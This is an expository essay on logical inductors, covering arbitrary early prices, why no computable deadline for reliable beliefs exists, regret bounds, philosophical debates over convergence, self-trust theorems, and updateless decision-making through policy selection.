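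The same default applies to sentences that are distant in length. On day n, the sentence "1+1+…+1 is even" with 2^n ones has price 0 unless one of the first n traders writes it within its allotted time. The false sentence "1+1+…+1 is odd", with the same number of ones, also has price 0 if none of those traders writes it in time.

The default also makes conditional probabilities meaningless given sentences outside the table. Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional probability of any sentence given a sentence with price 0 as 1, on the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. But when ψ has price 0 only because no trader has mentioned it, φ and "not φ" both have probability 1 given ψ. An agent therefore can't use these numbers to work out what would happen if ψ were true.

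### Why a logical inductor can be wrong on any finite number of days

A logical inductor other than LIA might avoid some of these errors, but the criterion does not require it to. Closure under Finite Perturbations allows a logical inductor to have any prices on finitely many days, such as a price of 0 for every sentence on day 23.

Suppose some trader exploits the market with the ruined day 23. We can then build a trader that exploits the original market. The new trader copies the first, except that wherever the first trader's formulas refer to a price from day 23, it uses the price from the ruined market. If the market's price tables are finite, as LIA's are, the new trader can store these prices in its program. From day 24 on, both traders face the same prices and place the same orders, so their net worths can differ only because of trades up to day 23. Those trades involve a finite number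 of shares, so the difference is bounded. The first trader's worth has a lower bound but no upper bound, so the same is true of the new trader's. The original market would therefore not have been a logical inductor either.

The argument also works in reverse, and it works whether prices are changed on one day or a million. The criterion therefore does not constrain prices on any finite stretch of days.

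Some sources of early error, however, are specific to LIA. A logical inductor need not have finite tables, a default price of 0, weights of 2^(−k−b) or one new trader per day. LIA's construction would work just as well with a default price of 0.5, since the fixed-point argument only concerns sentences that the firm trades. The prices of Goldbach's conjecture and its negation would then add up to 1 from the start, but a sentence of the form "φ and not φ" that was missing from the table would also have a price of 0.5.

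### Whether early prices could be better

Early prices can be arbitrary, but they can also be accurate, because Closure under Finite Perturbations allows improvements as well as damage. One could take any finite set of decidable sentences, work out which are true, and enter prices of 1 and 0 for them in the tables for the first million days, and the result would still be a logical inductor. But this only stores answers that somebody has already computed, so it doesn't help price a sentence that nobody can yet prove.

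Good starting prices also don't last by themselves. MarketMaker sets prices to suit the current order, and yesterday's prices matter only if a trader's formula refers to them or if they have changed how much money a trader has left. Suppose mathematicians filled in the first thousand tables with careful estimates and LIA took over on day 1,001. The price of any sentence that no active trader deals in would immediately drop to 0. To preserve the estimates, the list of traders would need an early one that buys below the previous day's price and sells above it.

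A better list of traders could help more, because its benefits continue after the first days. The proof that LIA is a logical inductor works for every computable list that contains all polynomial-time traders, so a designer can put any finite number of useful traders at the front, such as one that corrects violations of the rule for "and" and one that buys proven sentences. LIA would then price a proven theorem close to $1 much sooner. A designer can also change the weights, because the proof only needs the traders' total possible loss to be finite. If trader k's copies had a combined weight of 1/(k(k+1)) instead of 2^(−k), all traders together could still lose at most $2, but the 17th trader's capital would rise from 0.0015 cents to about 0.65 cents.

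A general preference for simple rules may be the best choice for subjects the designer did not foresee. Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical induction to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis about a series of observations and gives simpler ones more weight. Listing traders by program length would build a similar preference into LIA, but the original weights would make it extreme. A 100-bit program in place 2^100 would have a weight of about 2^(−2^100), compared with about 2^(−200) under the gentler weights above and about 2^(−100) if its weight were based directly on its length.

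Listing simpler traders first still leaves early prices partly arbitrary. Program length depends on the programming language, and for every trader that exploits a real pattern, the list also contains one that places the opposite orders. The bad trader eventually loses its money, but if it comes first, it starts with more capital than the good one and may dominate the price until then. The logical induction criterion does not rank the two orderings, since both produce logical inductors. Judging early prices requires another standard, such as their accuracy on a chosen set of questions by a chosen day.

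## Why no general deadline for reliable beliefs exists

A general deadline would be a rule that gives, for each sentence, a day from which its price stays close to its limit. Such a day exists for each sentence because every price converges, but no program can find one for every sentence of Peano arithmetic, even with a faster or better-designed inductor.

### What a day's prices cost

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for LIA. They call the running time underspecified because it depends on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and MarketMaker tries the prices. A lucky order could put suitable prices first, but an unlucky one makes the search infeasible even for a small market. For 20 sentences priced in whole cents, there are 101^20, or about 10^40, possible lists of prices, and MarketMaker may have to check each list against about a million combinations of truth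 values.

Some of this computing time is unavoidable, because no logical inductor over Peano arithmetic can compute its prices in polynomial time. Suppose a program could compute an inductor's prices for day n in polynomial time. A trader could then run that program to find the price of χ_n, the earlier sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents", and always bet on the right side. The trader obeys the continuity rule because it works out the price in advance and submits a fixed order. By placing one bet at a time, it keeps its risk bounded and exploits the market, which by definition no polynomial-time trader can do to a logical inductor.

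The market must therefore be slower than the traders it resists, so an inductor that only has to resist a narrower class, such as linear-time traders, could be faster. Garrabrant and colleagues also expect a trade-off between the time spent on each day's prices and the number of days before the prices come close to their limits, but leave its size as an open problem. Part of this trade-off comes from how the days are numbered. A procedure that publishes on day n the prices another procedure reaches on day 2^n needs fewer days but does far more work on each.

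Someone interested in a single question can't speed up LIA's progress on it either, because LIA has no way to concentrate its computing time on, say, Goldbach's conjecture and related sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying a less computationally demanding version in a limited domain, with very fast traders and an approximate method such as gradient descent for finding prices. They leave open whether it would learn logical patterns well in practice.

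### No program can compute a deadline for every sentence

Suppose a program d could compute, for every sentence φ, a day d(φ) from which the price of φ stays within 25 cents of its limit. We could compute d(φ), run the inductor up to that day, and answer "yes" if the price is above 50 cents and "no" otherwise. A theorem's price has limit $1, so on that day it is at least 75 cents and the answer is "yes". A refutable sentence's price has limit $0, so it is at most 25 cents and the answer is "no". An undecidable sentence also gets an answer, but it doesn't matter which.

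No program can do this. Two sets of sentences are *computably inseparable* if no program that always halts answers "yes" for everything in the first set and "no" for everything in the second. *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (2022) presents a theorem of Raymond Smullyan which implies that the provable and the refutable sentences of arithmetic are computably inseparable. The result covers every consistent theory whose theorems a program can list and which includes R, a very weak theory of arithmetic, so moving to stronger axioms doesn't help. *On Rosser theories* (2024) names Peano arithmetic and ZFC among the theories Smullyan's theorem covers.

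A self-referential sentence shows why separation fails. For any program that answers "yes" or "no" for every sentence, Gödel's methods give a sentence σ which states that the program answers "no" for σ. If the program answers "no", then σ is true, and Peano arithmetic can prove it by recording the program's run, so the program has answered "no" for a theorem. If it answers "yes", then σ is false and refutable, so the program has answered "yes" for a refutable sentence.

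For the deadline program d, let σ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on the day of its deadline is at most 50 cents". If σ is true, it is a theorem and its price that day should be within 25 cents of $1, but the price is at least 50 cents away. If σ is false, it is refutable and its price should be near $0, but the price is above 50 cents. This counterexample is decidable and only slightly longer than the descriptions of d and the inductor.

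Even a deadline as generous as Ack(L,L) days for a sentence of L symbols fails. A program can compute this deadline, so some decidable sentence misses it. Infinitely many do, because otherwise a program could store the exceptions in a table and use the deadline for the rest. The same holds for any other computable deadline.

The argument uses only the facts that a program can compute a logical inductor's prices and that these prices converge to $1 for theorems and $0 for refutable sentences. The conclusion therefore applies to every computable method with these limits. Examples include a market that resists fewer traders but keeps the same limits, and a simple method that prices each sentence at 50 cents until a proof or refutation appears. The simple method's price changes only once the question is settled, whereas a logical inductor's price of 97 cents may still change.

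Garrabrant and colleagues prove a related result about deadlines that apply only to theorems but work for every margin of error. Let f(φ, ε) be a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. For other sentences, f still returns a number, but the price need not stay above 1 − ε after that day. If a program could compute f, we could decide whether φ is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for some ε and a day after f(φ, ε) on which the price is 1 − ε or less.

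If φ is a theorem, only the search for a proof can succeed. If it is not, Non-Dogmatism keeps its limiting price below 1. If that limit is 0.97, for example, the price eventually stays below 0.99, so the other search succeeds with ε = 0.01. One of the two searches always ends, so we would have a method for deciding what Peano arithmetic can prove, but no such method exists.

### A deadline for Provability Induction

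A deadline for Provability Induction would apply to whole sequences. Suppose a program takes the description of any efficiently computable sequence and returns a day N such that, from that day on, the theorem's guarantee holds to within 25 cents, whether the sentences are all theorems or all refutable.

The constant sequence φ, φ, φ, … is efficiently computable, because the code that generates it can store φ as fixed text. Its prices on the main diagonal are P_1(φ), P_2(φ), P_3(φ), …, so the deadline program would give a day on which the price of φ shows whether φ is a theorem or refutable. This would again separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, so the deadline program can't exist.

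The argument assumes that the deadline program returns a day for every e.c. sequence, including sequences of undecidable sentences and sequences that mix theorems with refutable sentences. If the program could run forever on some of these, there would be no contradiction, because a program that searches for a proof or a refutation also distinguishes theorems from refutable sentences if it can run forever on undecidable ones. But then nobody could know in advance whether the deadline program would ever return a day.

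### Where deadlines remain possible

For any finite set of sentences, one of the required days is the latest, and a program can print that number, although finding it is difficult. Deadlines also remain possible for infinite families of sentences that a program can decide, such as the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, which Mojżesz Presburger showed to be decidable in 1929. Because a program can separate the theorems of this arithmetic from its refutable sentences, a deadline would not lead to a contradiction, but one would still have to prove it for the particular inductor.

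Part of the argument also doesn't apply to some undecidable theories. *Essential Hereditary Undecidability* (2022) cites a theory constructed by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht in 1961. No program can decide what this theory or any consistent extension of it proves, yet a program can separate the theory's theorems from its refutable sentences. The argument above therefore doesn't rule out a deadline with a margin of 25 cents for this theory. Garrabrant and colleagues' argument still rules out deadlines that work for every margin, since it requires only that the theory be undecidable.

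As the title of *There are no minimal effectively inseparable theories* (2022) indicates, for every theory with this strong form of inseparability, there is a weaker theory that also has it.

### Limits on mistakes instead of dates

Limiting the number of mistakes is easier than predicting when the last one will happen. Suppose the tenth trader on LIA's list waits for a proof of φ and then buys one share a day whenever the price is at most 75 cents. These purchases carry no risk, so Budgeter never reduces them. By the earlier limit on gains, the trader's copy with a $1 budget can gain at most 3 × 2^11 dollars, or $6,144. Each purchase gains at least 25 cents, so the price can be that low on at most 24,576 days after the trader begins buying. These days could be scattered over any length of time, so the limit doesn't give a deadline.

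Solomonoff's theory of prediction has a similar guarantee. The error on each bit of a computable sequence is 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the correct bit. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) restates the result that these errors sum to at most k · ln 2 plus a constant, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program, the sum is at most about 693 plus the constant. The number of times the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of 75 per cent or less is therefore at most about 2,773 plus four times the constant. This bound also does not determine where in the sequence those bits fall.

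In the case closer to mathematics, a pattern fixes some bits and leaves the others unpredictable. For example, every even bit might repeat the odd bit before it. An earlier proof that predictions of the fixed bits become accurate relied on an unpublished result and gave no rate. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* now gives upper bounds on how fast the errors shrink.

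These guarantees come from Solomonoff's method, which no program can carry out. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) obtains a finite bound on a predictor's total expected excess error relative to a given model, but the predictor needs an oracle that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. No program can replace this oracle either.

Computable methods in online learning do have bounds for a finite number of rounds. When losses are between 0 and 1 per round, a standard method for combining the advice of N experts keeps its total loss after T rounds within √(T · ln N / 2) of the best expert's. With 100 experts, the gap is at most about 15 after 100 rounds and about 152 after 10,000, so the bound on the average gap per round falls from about 0.15 to about 0.015.

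Markets can also yield such bounds. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) studies how to choose prediction ranges that contain the true value with a set frequency. It represents each round as trading in two stocks, then converts a guarantee about the trader's wealth into a bound on regret.

The bound for experts assumes that the learner sees each outcome before the next round and that the list of experts is finite. A logical inductor faces infinitely many traders, and no computable function limits how long it must wait for proofs. Long delays can make low regret impossible, as in the example of the repeated coins. The bound also compares the learner with the best expert, who may predict poorly. It covers the total over many rounds, so a gap of 152 over 10,000 rounds still allows the learner to be completely wrong in the last 100.

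### The old objection to convergence

Philosophers have long argued about the value of a convergence guarantee that gives no rate. *Convergence to the Truth* (2024) traces the tradition of judging methods by their long-run success to Charles Sanders Peirce, who defended induction by arguing that it "must in the long run produce a convergence (though irregular) to the truth".

Hans Reichenbach gave a precise version in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He proposed estimating a coin's long-run frequency of heads by the frequency observed so far. If the long-run frequency exists, these estimates converge to it. They still converge if one adds a correction that shrinks to zero, as Reichenbach recognized. Wesley Salmon developed this into an objection in *The Foundations of Scientific Inference* (1967). For any finite set of observations and any estimate, some convergent rule gives that estimate.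 For example, a rule could answer 90 per cent for the first trillion tosses whatever happens, and use the observed frequency from then on.

The objection applies unchanged to logical inductors, since the criterion permits arbitrary prices on finitely many days. A defender can reply that convergence is still a useful minimum, because it excludes methods that repeat the same mistake forever. That is a reason to prefer a logical inductor to a method without that guarantee, but it doesn't help us judge the price of a particular sentence today.

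Another reply replaces convergence with bounds on regret. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that results about prediction with expert advice are at the core of Gerhard Schurz's "meta-inductive" approach to the problem of induction. Regret bounds help a reasoner who makes many similar predictions and soon learns the answers, because the bound then applies after a known number of rounds. They are much less useful to someone who must make a single decision based on a sentence that nobody will prove for a million years.

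### Lin's stronger forms of convergence

In *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2022) tries to derive a rule for the short run from stricter demands on the long run. The example is whether all ravens are black. After each observation, a method answers "yes", answers "no", or suspends judgment.

In the easy version of the problem, if a non-black raven exists, someone will eventually see one, but no fixed number of observations is always enough. A method that relied on the first 1,000 ravens would fail if the 1,001st were the first white one. In the hard version, there may be a white raven that nobody ever sees. No method can then converge to the truth in every possible world, because the world with the hidden raven produces the same observations as a world without it.

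Lin therefore asks for the best that a method can still achieve. The method should converge to the truth in almost all worlds, in a topological sense that treats the exceptions as negligible. No other method should converge to the truth in all of those worlds and more. The method should also be *stable*, meaning that it never abandons the true answer after giving it.

Together, Lin's demands prevent a method from answering "no" before a non-black raven appears. Suppose it answers "no" after ten black ravens. Because it converges almost everywhere, it must switch to "yes" after some longer run of observations without a non-black raven. But the same observations could come from a world with a white raven that has not yet been observed. In that world, "no" was true and the method gave it up, which the demands forbid.

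This improves on plain convergence because it forbids certain answers on every finite day. But it sets no date by which the method must answer "yes". A method that suspends judgment for the first trillion observations and then answers normally meets all three demands.

The version for probabilities has a similar gap. It requires the probability that all ravens are black to be at least 50 per cent until a non-black raven appears, and to approach 100 per cent if none ever does. Lin gives an example in which this probability is 1/(1 + (2/3)^n) after n observations without a non-black raven. That is 60 per cent after one observation and about 98 per cent after ten. The probability rises this fast because the example assumes that, if some ravens are not black, each observation has a one-in-three chance of revealing one. If that chance were one in a million, the example would still meet both requirements,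 but the probability would be barely above 50 per cent after ten observations.

Lin's approach conflicts with logical induction when applied to arithmetic. Goldbach's conjecture resembles the easy raven problem, because checking even numbers one by one eventually reveals any counterexample. The rule "answer yes until a counterexample appears" therefore converges to the truth, whether or not the conjecture is provable. A logical inductor doesn't follow this rule, because Non-Dogmatism keeps the price of a true but unprovable conjecture from approaching $1.

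Stability is also a poor fit for inconclusive evidence. In the version for probabilities, the probability of a true hypothesis must never fall once it is above 50 per cent. Suppose a market prices many sentences at 60 cents, and a partial calculation later lowers some of them to 40 cents. If 40 cents is an accurate price, about 40 per cent of the lowered sentences are true, and each of these violates stability. A market that keeps every sentence at 50 cents until a proof arrives would satisfy stability, but its prices would not help anyone who has to act before then.

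## What an inductor believes about its own later beliefs

An inductor's prices today include forecasts of its later prices. These forecasts matter to someone who has to act on a sentence that nobody can yet prove but may be able to wait, because no program can compute a day by which every price will be reliable. The market is a program, and theories such as Peano arithmetic can describe what programs compute, so "The price of φ on day one million is above 70 cents" is a sentence with a price today. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about how such prices relate to the price of φ.

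### Introspection

The simplest case is a sentence about the prices of the same day. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be an e.c. sequence, and let a_n and b_n be limits that a quick program can write out, possibly as continuous functions of the market's prices. Choose any e.c. sequence of positive margins δ_n that shrinks to 0. By the *Introspection* theorem, there are positive numbers ε_n, also shrinking to 0, such that for every n:

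- If P_n(φ_n) lies between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, the price on day n of "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n" is above 1 − ε_n.
- If P_n(φ_n) lies outside the range from a_n − δ_n to b_n + δ_n, that price is below ε_n.

Suppose the limits are 70 and 80 cents and the margin has shrunk to 1 cent. For large n, if φ_n costs 75 cents, the sentence "φ_n costs between 70 and 80 cents today" costs nearly $1. If φ_n costs 60 cents, that sentence costs almost nothing. If φ_n costs 70.5 cents, the theorem doesn't constrain that sentence's price.

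Sentences about their own prices fall in this gap. Take χ_n again, "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If its price were 40 cents, Introspection would put the price of "χ_n costs less than 50 cents" near $1. But χ_n is that same sentence, so this is a contradiction. If its price were 60 cents, Introspection would put it near $0, which is also a contradiction. The price must therefore approach 50 cents, and the *Paradox Resistance* theorem proves the same for any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1. For large n, the price is so close to the threshold that traders can't tell which side it is on.

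### Expected later prices

A later price is a number, so a forecast of it needs an expected value. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that the axioms define uniquely, such as the output of a program. Its expected value on day n is the average of n prices:

E_n(X) = [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")] / n.

An average of prices always stays between 0 and 1. A more familiar formula, which divides the range into intervals and weights each by the probability that X lies in it, could exceed 1 because an early market might give high prices to several intervals at once.

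Let f be a deferral function, which names a later day f(n) for each day n. For every e.c. sequence of such quantities X_n, the theorem of *Expected Future Expectations* states that

E_n(X_n) − E_n("E_{f(n)}(X_n)") approaches 0 as n grows.

In other words, the expected value today comes to match today's forecast of the expected value on day f(n). The version for sentences is called *No Expected Net Update*:

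P_n(φ_n) − E_n("P_{f(n)}(φ_n)") approaches 0 as n grows.

Ordinary probability theory has a similar rule for observations. A detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of Miss Scarlet's guilt should already be convinced today. Further computation also changes a logical inductor's prices, and the theorem covers those changes too.

The rule holds because a trader could profit from repeated violations. Suppose φ_n costs 10 cents on day n, while the expected value of its price on day f(n) is 15 cents. The trader buys a share of φ_n for 10 cents and sells, for 15 cents, a bundle of shares that pays the later price. On day f(n) that price is known, and by Introspection the bundle costs about the same as φ_n. The trader reverses both trades and keeps about 5 cents. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could repeat this forever.

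### Expecting a change without expecting a direction

Under this rule, an inductor can still expect its prices to change. Let φ_n be "the Ack(n,n)-th digit of π is a 7", and assume as before that no quick rule can predict these digits. The price of φ_n on day n then approaches 10 cents as n grows. Let f(n) be a day late enough for a direct computation of the digit to finish. As with Unbiasedness From Feedback, for large n the price of φ_n on day f(n) is close to $1 or close to $0, even if no proof has appeared yet.

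The expected later price is still 10 cents, because 0.1 × $1 + 0.9 × $0 = $0.10. For large n, the market also prices "φ_n will cost more than 99 cents on day f(n)" at about 10 cents, since that sentence is true exactly when φ_n is. It prices "φ_n will cost between 9 and 11 cents on day f(n)" at almost nothing. The expected size of the price move is 18 cents, from a 10 per cent chance of a 90-cent rise and a 90 per cent chance of a 10-cent fall.

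### Why an average is not enough

Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) point out that a reasoner could satisfy No Expected Net Update while completely distrusting its later beliefs. Suppose a reasoner gives φ a probability of 50 per cent today, and is certain that it will later work out whether φ is true but get the answer backwards, giving φ a probability of 0 if it is true and 100 per cent if it is false. The expected later probability is 50 per cent, the same as today's, so the rule holds.

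*No Expected Net Update under Conditionals* excludes this. Let w_{f(n)} be a weight between 0 and 1 that a quick program can write out and that may depend continuously on the prices through day f(n). Then

E_n("X_n · w_{f(n)}") − E_n("E_{f(n)}(X_n) · w_{f(n)}") approaches 0 as n grows.

The weight picks out some of the possible later situations, and the forecast has to balance within those as well. For the backwards reasoner, let X be 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise, and let the weight count only cases where the later price is high. φ is always false in those cases, so the first expected value is 0, but the second is 0.5 because the later price is $1 half the time. A logical inductor can't maintain such a gap along an e.c. sequence.

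The *Self-Trust* theorem follows from the same argument. Let 1(φ_n) be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. Let p_n be a threshold that a quick program can write out, again possibly from the market's prices, and let δ_n be positive and e.c. Define a switch S_n that is 0 if the price of φ_n on day f(n) is at most p_n, 1 if that price is above p_n + δ_n, and rises evenly in between. The theorem states that

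lim inf ( E_n("1(φ_n) · S_n") − p_n · E_n("S_n") ) ≥ 0.

Roughly, the inductor's current probability for φ_n, conditional on the later price being above p, is at least p. An inductor may price φ_n at 10 cents and still give it a probability of about 95 per cent or more conditional on its later price exceeding 95 cents. This reading requires the expected value of S_n to stay away from 0. If the market's probability for such a high later price shrinks to 0, both terms shrink to 0 as well, and the inequality holds whatever the conditional probability is.

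Deductive logic has no counterpart to this theorem. The analogous form of trust would require a theory to prove, for every sentence φ, that if it proves φ, then φ is true. When φ is a contradiction, this amounts to the theory proving its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a sufficiently strong theory can do that only if it is inconsistent.

### How the gradual switch avoids paradox

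Self-Trust would be false if it used a sharp threshold instead of the gradual switch. Let λ_n be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day f(n) is below 50 cents". Its price on day f(n) approaches 50 cents for the same reason that χ_n's price does, and its price on day n also approaches 50 cents, by Preemptive Learning.

The sharp condition that the later price is 50 cents or more implies that λ_n is false. The axioms therefore refute "λ_n is true and will cost at least 50 cents on day f(n)", and the price of this conjunction approaches 0. The condition itself is equivalent to the negation of λ_n and costs about 50 cents. The conditional probability of λ_n is therefore about 0, while a sharp version of Self-Trust would require at least 50 per cent. The low figure is sensible because anyone who learns exactly which side of 50 cents the later price falls on also learns whether λ_n is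 true.

The gradual switch indicates only roughly whether the later price is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 cents and the switch rises from 0 to 1 over the next half cent. If the later price is within a hundredth of a cent of 50 cents, the switch is at most 0.02. Its expected value is then close to 0, so the theorem imposes almost no constraint. With a threshold of 49 cents, a later price near 50 cents turns the switch fully on. The theorem then requires λ_n to cost at least about 49 cents today, and its price of about 50 cents meets that requirement.

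### Acting now or waiting

An agent can use these forecasts to estimate how much an answer is worth before anyone has it. Suppose an option costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the Ackermann sentence φ_n is true. At a probability of 10 per cent, buying now has an expected value of 0.1 × $1 − $0.40, a loss of 30 cents. If the agent waits until day f(n) and buys only if φ_n is true, it has a 10 per cent chance of gaining 60 cents, for an expected value of 6 cents. Never buying has an expected value of zero, so waiting is worthwhile if it costs less than 6 cents. At a thousandth of a cent per day, the agent could wait just under 6,000 days.

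The comparison changes if the option is cheap enough to be worth buying now. If it costs 5 cents, buying now is worth 5 cents and waiting is worth 0.1 × 95, or 9.5 cents, so the agent should pay at most 4.5 cents to wait. If the value of the later purchase instead shrinks by 1 per cent for each day of delay, waiting is better for up to 63 days and worse after that.

A partial answer can be worth waiting for too. Suppose a shorter calculation will raise the price of one sentence in five to 50 cents and lower the others to 0. Buying the 40-cent option only if the sentence's price rises to 50 cents has an expected gain of 10 cents in one case out of five, or 2 cents overall. This calculation treats a later price of 50 cents as a real 50 per cent chance, which No Expected Net Update alone does not justify. If the backwards reasoner waited, it would buy exactly when φ is false. It would lose 40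 cents half the time, for an average loss of 20 cents, whereas buying at once at its present probability of 50 per cent has an expected gain of 10 cents.

For a logical inductor, the justification comes from the theorem about conditionals. Let the weight be the number of shares the agent buys on day f(n), rising gradually from 0 to 1 once the price passes 40 cents. On day n, the expected profit is then about the same as if each share were worth its price on day f(n). Since the agent buys only above 40 cents, the expected profit can't be much below 0 when n is large. The argument assumes that the option stays available and that its payoff doesn't depend on whether the agent waits; in some decisions, an agent does better by not using what it learns later.

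### When the forecast is itself an early belief

The value of waiting comes from today's prices, which can be as wrong as the price of φ_n. All the theorems about later prices are asymptotic, with a separate, unknown day N for each e.c. sequence and each deferral function. For a particular sentence and day, Garrabrant and colleagues write that it is hard to say whether the market will be right about its own price, because its prices may not yet reflect how the two sentences are connected.

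Suppose that on an early day the market prices φ at 10 cents but "φ will cost nearly $1 on day f(n)" at 70 cents. An agent that relies on the second price will value waiting at 0.7 × 60, or 42 cents, and might pay 30 cents for something worth 0.1 × 60, or 6 cents. In LIA, an agent can also undervalue waiting by default. If no active trader deals in sentences about the later price of φ, all n prices in the average are 0, so the expected later price is 0 and waiting looks worthless.

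A market's forecasts can agree perfectly with one another and still be wrong. Suppose every φ_n is provable, but the market's prices on day n do not yet reflect this pattern. The market prices φ_n at 10 cents and assigns a 10 per cent chance to a later price near $1. Today's price equals the expected later price, and a high later price counts as good evidence for φ_n, so the error does not show up in any of the theorems' equations. The agent values waiting at 6 cents and refuses to buy now, although buying is certain to gain 60 cents. If every φ_n were refutable instead, the same prices would lead the agent to pay up to 6 cents for an answer that could never result in a purchase.

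Trust in later prices therefore can't be used to estimate how far off today's price is. An expected change of zero means only that the market's prices don't indicate whether today's price is too high or too low. The price on any particular later day is also not guaranteed to be better than today's, since the criterion allows bad prices on finitely many days and f(n) could be one of them.

The agent also can't spend its 6 cents to get the answer from the inductor sooner, because the inductor doesn't choose which sentences to work on. For a digit of π, the agent could run the computation separately if that costs less. For Goldbach's conjecture, nobody knows which computation to run. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an algorithm with limited resources that uses a partly trained inductor to predict which other mathematical facts are likely to bear on the conjecture, then decides what to compute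 based on those predictions. Sometimes it would decide that the best use of its resources is to train the inductor further. They call these ideas "purely speculative".

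## Choosing a policy early and acting on later beliefs

Waiting for a more accurate price usually helps if the delay does little harm. In some decisions, however, an agent does better if its action does not depend on what it learns later. Such an agent has reason to choose its policy early, but it must then rely on early prices, which may be very inaccurate.

### A bet on a logical coin

The standard example is a bet on a *logical coin*, a sentence that is already true or false but the agent cannot yet settle which. A reliable predictor, usually called Omega, names a distant digit of π. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even.

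Let q be the price of "the digit is odd". A policy of paying when asked is worth

10,000q − 100(1 − q) = 10,100q − 100

dollars, and refusing is worth nothing. At a price of 0.5, paying is worth $4,950. Now suppose the agent computes the digit before deciding and finds that it is even. Paying then simply costs $100, so an agent that acts on its latest prices refuses. Omega can foresee the refusal, so the same agent gets nothing when the digit is odd.

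The forum post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for early commitment with the example of an AI that must write a program to face the bet in its place. The AI lacks the computing power to work out the digit, but the program will have enough. If the AI assigns a probability of 0.5 to the digit being even, it should write a program that still pays after finding that the digit is even. Decision theorists call an agent *updateless* if it follows the plan that looked best before the information arrived. The same post points out that this is demanding, since the agent might have to honour bargains that only help copies of itself in worlds where 2+2=5, even after calculating that 2+2=4.

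The argument also depends on a reasonable early price. The two policies are equally good at q = 100/10,100, or about 0.0099. If the early market prices "the digit is odd" at half a cent, paying seems to lose $49.50, and the agent turns down a policy worth $4,950 at even odds. If no trader deals in the sentence yet, LIA's default price of 0 makes paying seem to lose the full $100. An agent that looks up "the digit is even" separately may find that its price is also 0. Both policies then seem worth nothing, and the choice depends on how the agent breaks ties.

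### Why a logical inductor has no prior to return to

A Bayesian agent could handle the bet by choosing the plan that looks best according to its prior, the probability distribution it had before seeing any evidence. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant explains that a logical inductor's beliefs do not take the form of a prior updated on evidence. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt at a substitute that confused uncertainty about which axioms are true with uncertainty about what they imply. An agent can be unsure which axioms are true and still have worked out what they imply about a digit.

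Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns actions the agent never takes. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and a trader with most of the market's wealth bets that taking the $10 would pay 0. The agent follows the prices and takes the $5, which voids the conditional bet, so the trader never loses anything. The usual remedy is *exploration*, in which the agent occasionally picks an action at random, so that false conditional bets lose money.

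Random exploration only teaches the agent what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose a predictor with the same beliefs as the agent pays a large bonus whenever it expects the agent to take the $5. When the agent takes the $10 at random, the predictor has not foreseen it and the bonus stays the same, so the $10 looks better every time the agent tries it. The agent learns to take the $10 almost always, the predictor learns to expect this, and the bonus disappears.

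Demski made two proposals in 2017 that led up to policy selection. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* ranks strategies by their average result over a sequence of similar problems. Over successive digits of π, always paying earns about $4,950 per round if odd and even digits are equally common. Demski proves that his agent does about as well in the long run as the best strategy on a finite list, provided that the averages converge and the effects of early mistakes wear off. But the best strategy depends on the sequence, and if the sequence contains only the problems with even digits, refusing is best, although the agent faces the same request in each.

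In the second proposal, *Predictable Exploration*, an early market determines how the agent explores, so anyone with more computing time can foresee the experiments. The agent also tests whole rules of behaviour instead of single actions. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, predictable cooperation encourages the other player to defect. A predictable rule such as "cooperate slightly more often than you expect the other player to" gives that player a reason to cooperate.

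### How policy selection works

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) turns these ideas into a procedure. An agent that acts on day n chooses a policy on a much earlier day s(n), for instance log n. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that acts on day 1,048,576 chooses its policy on day 20. It then runs the market until day 1,048,576 and uses the policy to choose an action based on that day's prices.

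A policy is a program that receives the price table P_n and returns an action. For the coin bet, one policy is "pay when asked" and another is "pay unless the price of 'the digit is odd' is below 1 cent". The rule "take whichever action has the highest expected value on day n" is also a policy, so a policy chosen using the early market can base the whole decision on the later one. Policies can be simple because the later price table already contains the results of long computations.

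Write m for the selection day s(n), 𝒫_n for the set of policies under consideration, and U(x) for the agent's payoff in problem number x. The procedure is then:

best_n = the policy p in 𝒫_n with the largest E_m( U(x) | s(x) = m and policy(x) = p )

policy_n = a random member of 𝒫_n if the agent is exploring, and best_n otherwise

action on day n = policy_n(P_n)

The first line uses the selection-day market to estimate the agent's payoff under each policy. The second line makes the agent try every policy occasionally, so that these conditional estimates are based on experience. Demski generates the random choices from sentences that refer to the selection-day market's own prices, much like the earlier sentence χ_n. That market cannot predict when the agent will explore, but a predictor with more computing time can. The market therefore learns how such predictors respond to each policy.

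The set of policies has to grow with n, or it might never include the best one, but it has to grow slowly. Suppose it contains 1,000 policies that are all worth $5, and the market's estimates are off by up to $3. The highest estimate is then probably close to $8, and the agent picks that policy because of the error. If the set grew faster than the market could learn about new policies, the agent could keep making this mistake forever, even though the estimate for each policy eventually became accurate.

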